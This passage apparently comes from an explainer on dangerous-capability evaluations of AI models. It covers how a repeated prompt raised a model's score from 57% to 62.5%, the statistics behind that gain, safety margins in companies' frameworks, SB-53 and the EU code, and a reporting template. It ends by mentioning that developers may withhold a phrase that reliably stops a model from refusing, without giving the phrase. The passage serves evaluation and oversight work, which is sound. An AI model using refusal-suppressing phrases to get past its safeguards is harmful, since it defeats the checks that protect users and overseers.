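| Repeated | 250 | 62.5% | 57.8% to 67.2% |

With the repeated prompt, the model correctly answered 40 questions that it had missed before and missed 18 that it had answered correctly. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand (McNemar's test). The neutral text rules out prompt length as the main cause of the gain. A gain of 5.5 points would be large for a model that can reason, but Gemini 3 Flash gained about as much on one set of visual mathematics problems.

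Even if the company fixed the plain prompt in advance, its score of 57% doesn't show that the model is below the 60% threshold, because the confidence interval extends to almost 62%. The repeated prompt doesn't prove that the model is above the threshold either. Its interval starts below 58%, and ruling out 60% at this score would take about 1,450 questions. But the repeated prompt does show that a user can probably get several more points out of the model by attaching the photograph and the question twice. The company therefore lacks evidence that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and should add the safeguards.

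Reading the responses could make the evidence for an effect of repetition much weaker, but also weaken the company's argument that the model is safely below 60%. Suppose that in 9 of the 40 gains, the model had also answered correctly with the plain prompt, but the scoring program misread its answer. That leaves 31 gains and 18 losses, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.06), but the correction also raises the plain score to 237, or 59.3%. If instead an expert had chosen words to emphasize and had given away part of the solution, the company could discard the higher score and keep the 57% with its original margin of error.

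A safety margin would have prevented the dispute. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include one because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. If this company had planned to act at 55%, the plain score would have been enough to require action, whatever the variants showed. A model that scored 54% would still raise the same question, but the margin would make a mistake there less serious.

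Few companies have thresholds this precise. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 companies' safety frameworks and scored all of them below 25% on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" and give nothing to measure, so no one can tell from a five-point gain whether a model has crossed them. The wording may come to matter legally. A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A framework that specifies a score should also specify whether the score comes from a standard prompt or from the best prompt found.

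Evaluators who compare two models also need to run any changed prompt on both. Under the EU code, a company can treat a new model as similarly safe to an older reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on light benchmarks. The company then doesn't have to bring in independent external evaluators. Suppose the reference model scores 58% and the new one 57% with the plain prompt, but repeating the prompt raises the new model to 62%. If repetition also raises the reference model to 63%, the new model still scores no higher. If the reference model stays at 58%, the new model is probably more capable than its plain-prompt score indicated.

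The report on the troubleshooting test could fit on one page. This template combines items that McCaslin and colleagues require with a record of the variants:

| Item | Entry for this case |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Exact version and test date, helpful-only |
| Setup | Reasoning on, token limit, tools, sampling settings |
| Variants planned in advance | Repeated, reordered, emphasized, with the full text of each |
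| Pilot, 100 questions | Repeated +5, reordered −1, emphasized +1 |
| Final test, 400 questions | Plain 57.0%, control 57.8%, repeated 62.5%, with intervals |
| Changed results | 40 gains, 18 losses |
| Refusals and misread answers | Number for each prompt, before and after correction |
| Who could use the change | Any user who can attach a file twice |
| Threshold and decision | 60%, treated as reached |
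| Other elicitation | Scaffolds and fine-tuning tried, with results |

Some entries may be too sensitive to publish. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer withhold details that could help attackers get around safeguards, as long as it shares them with at least one outside body, such as a government AI institute. Developers have little reason to keep a repeated prompt secret, but they may have good reason to withhold a phrase that reliably stops a model from refusing.
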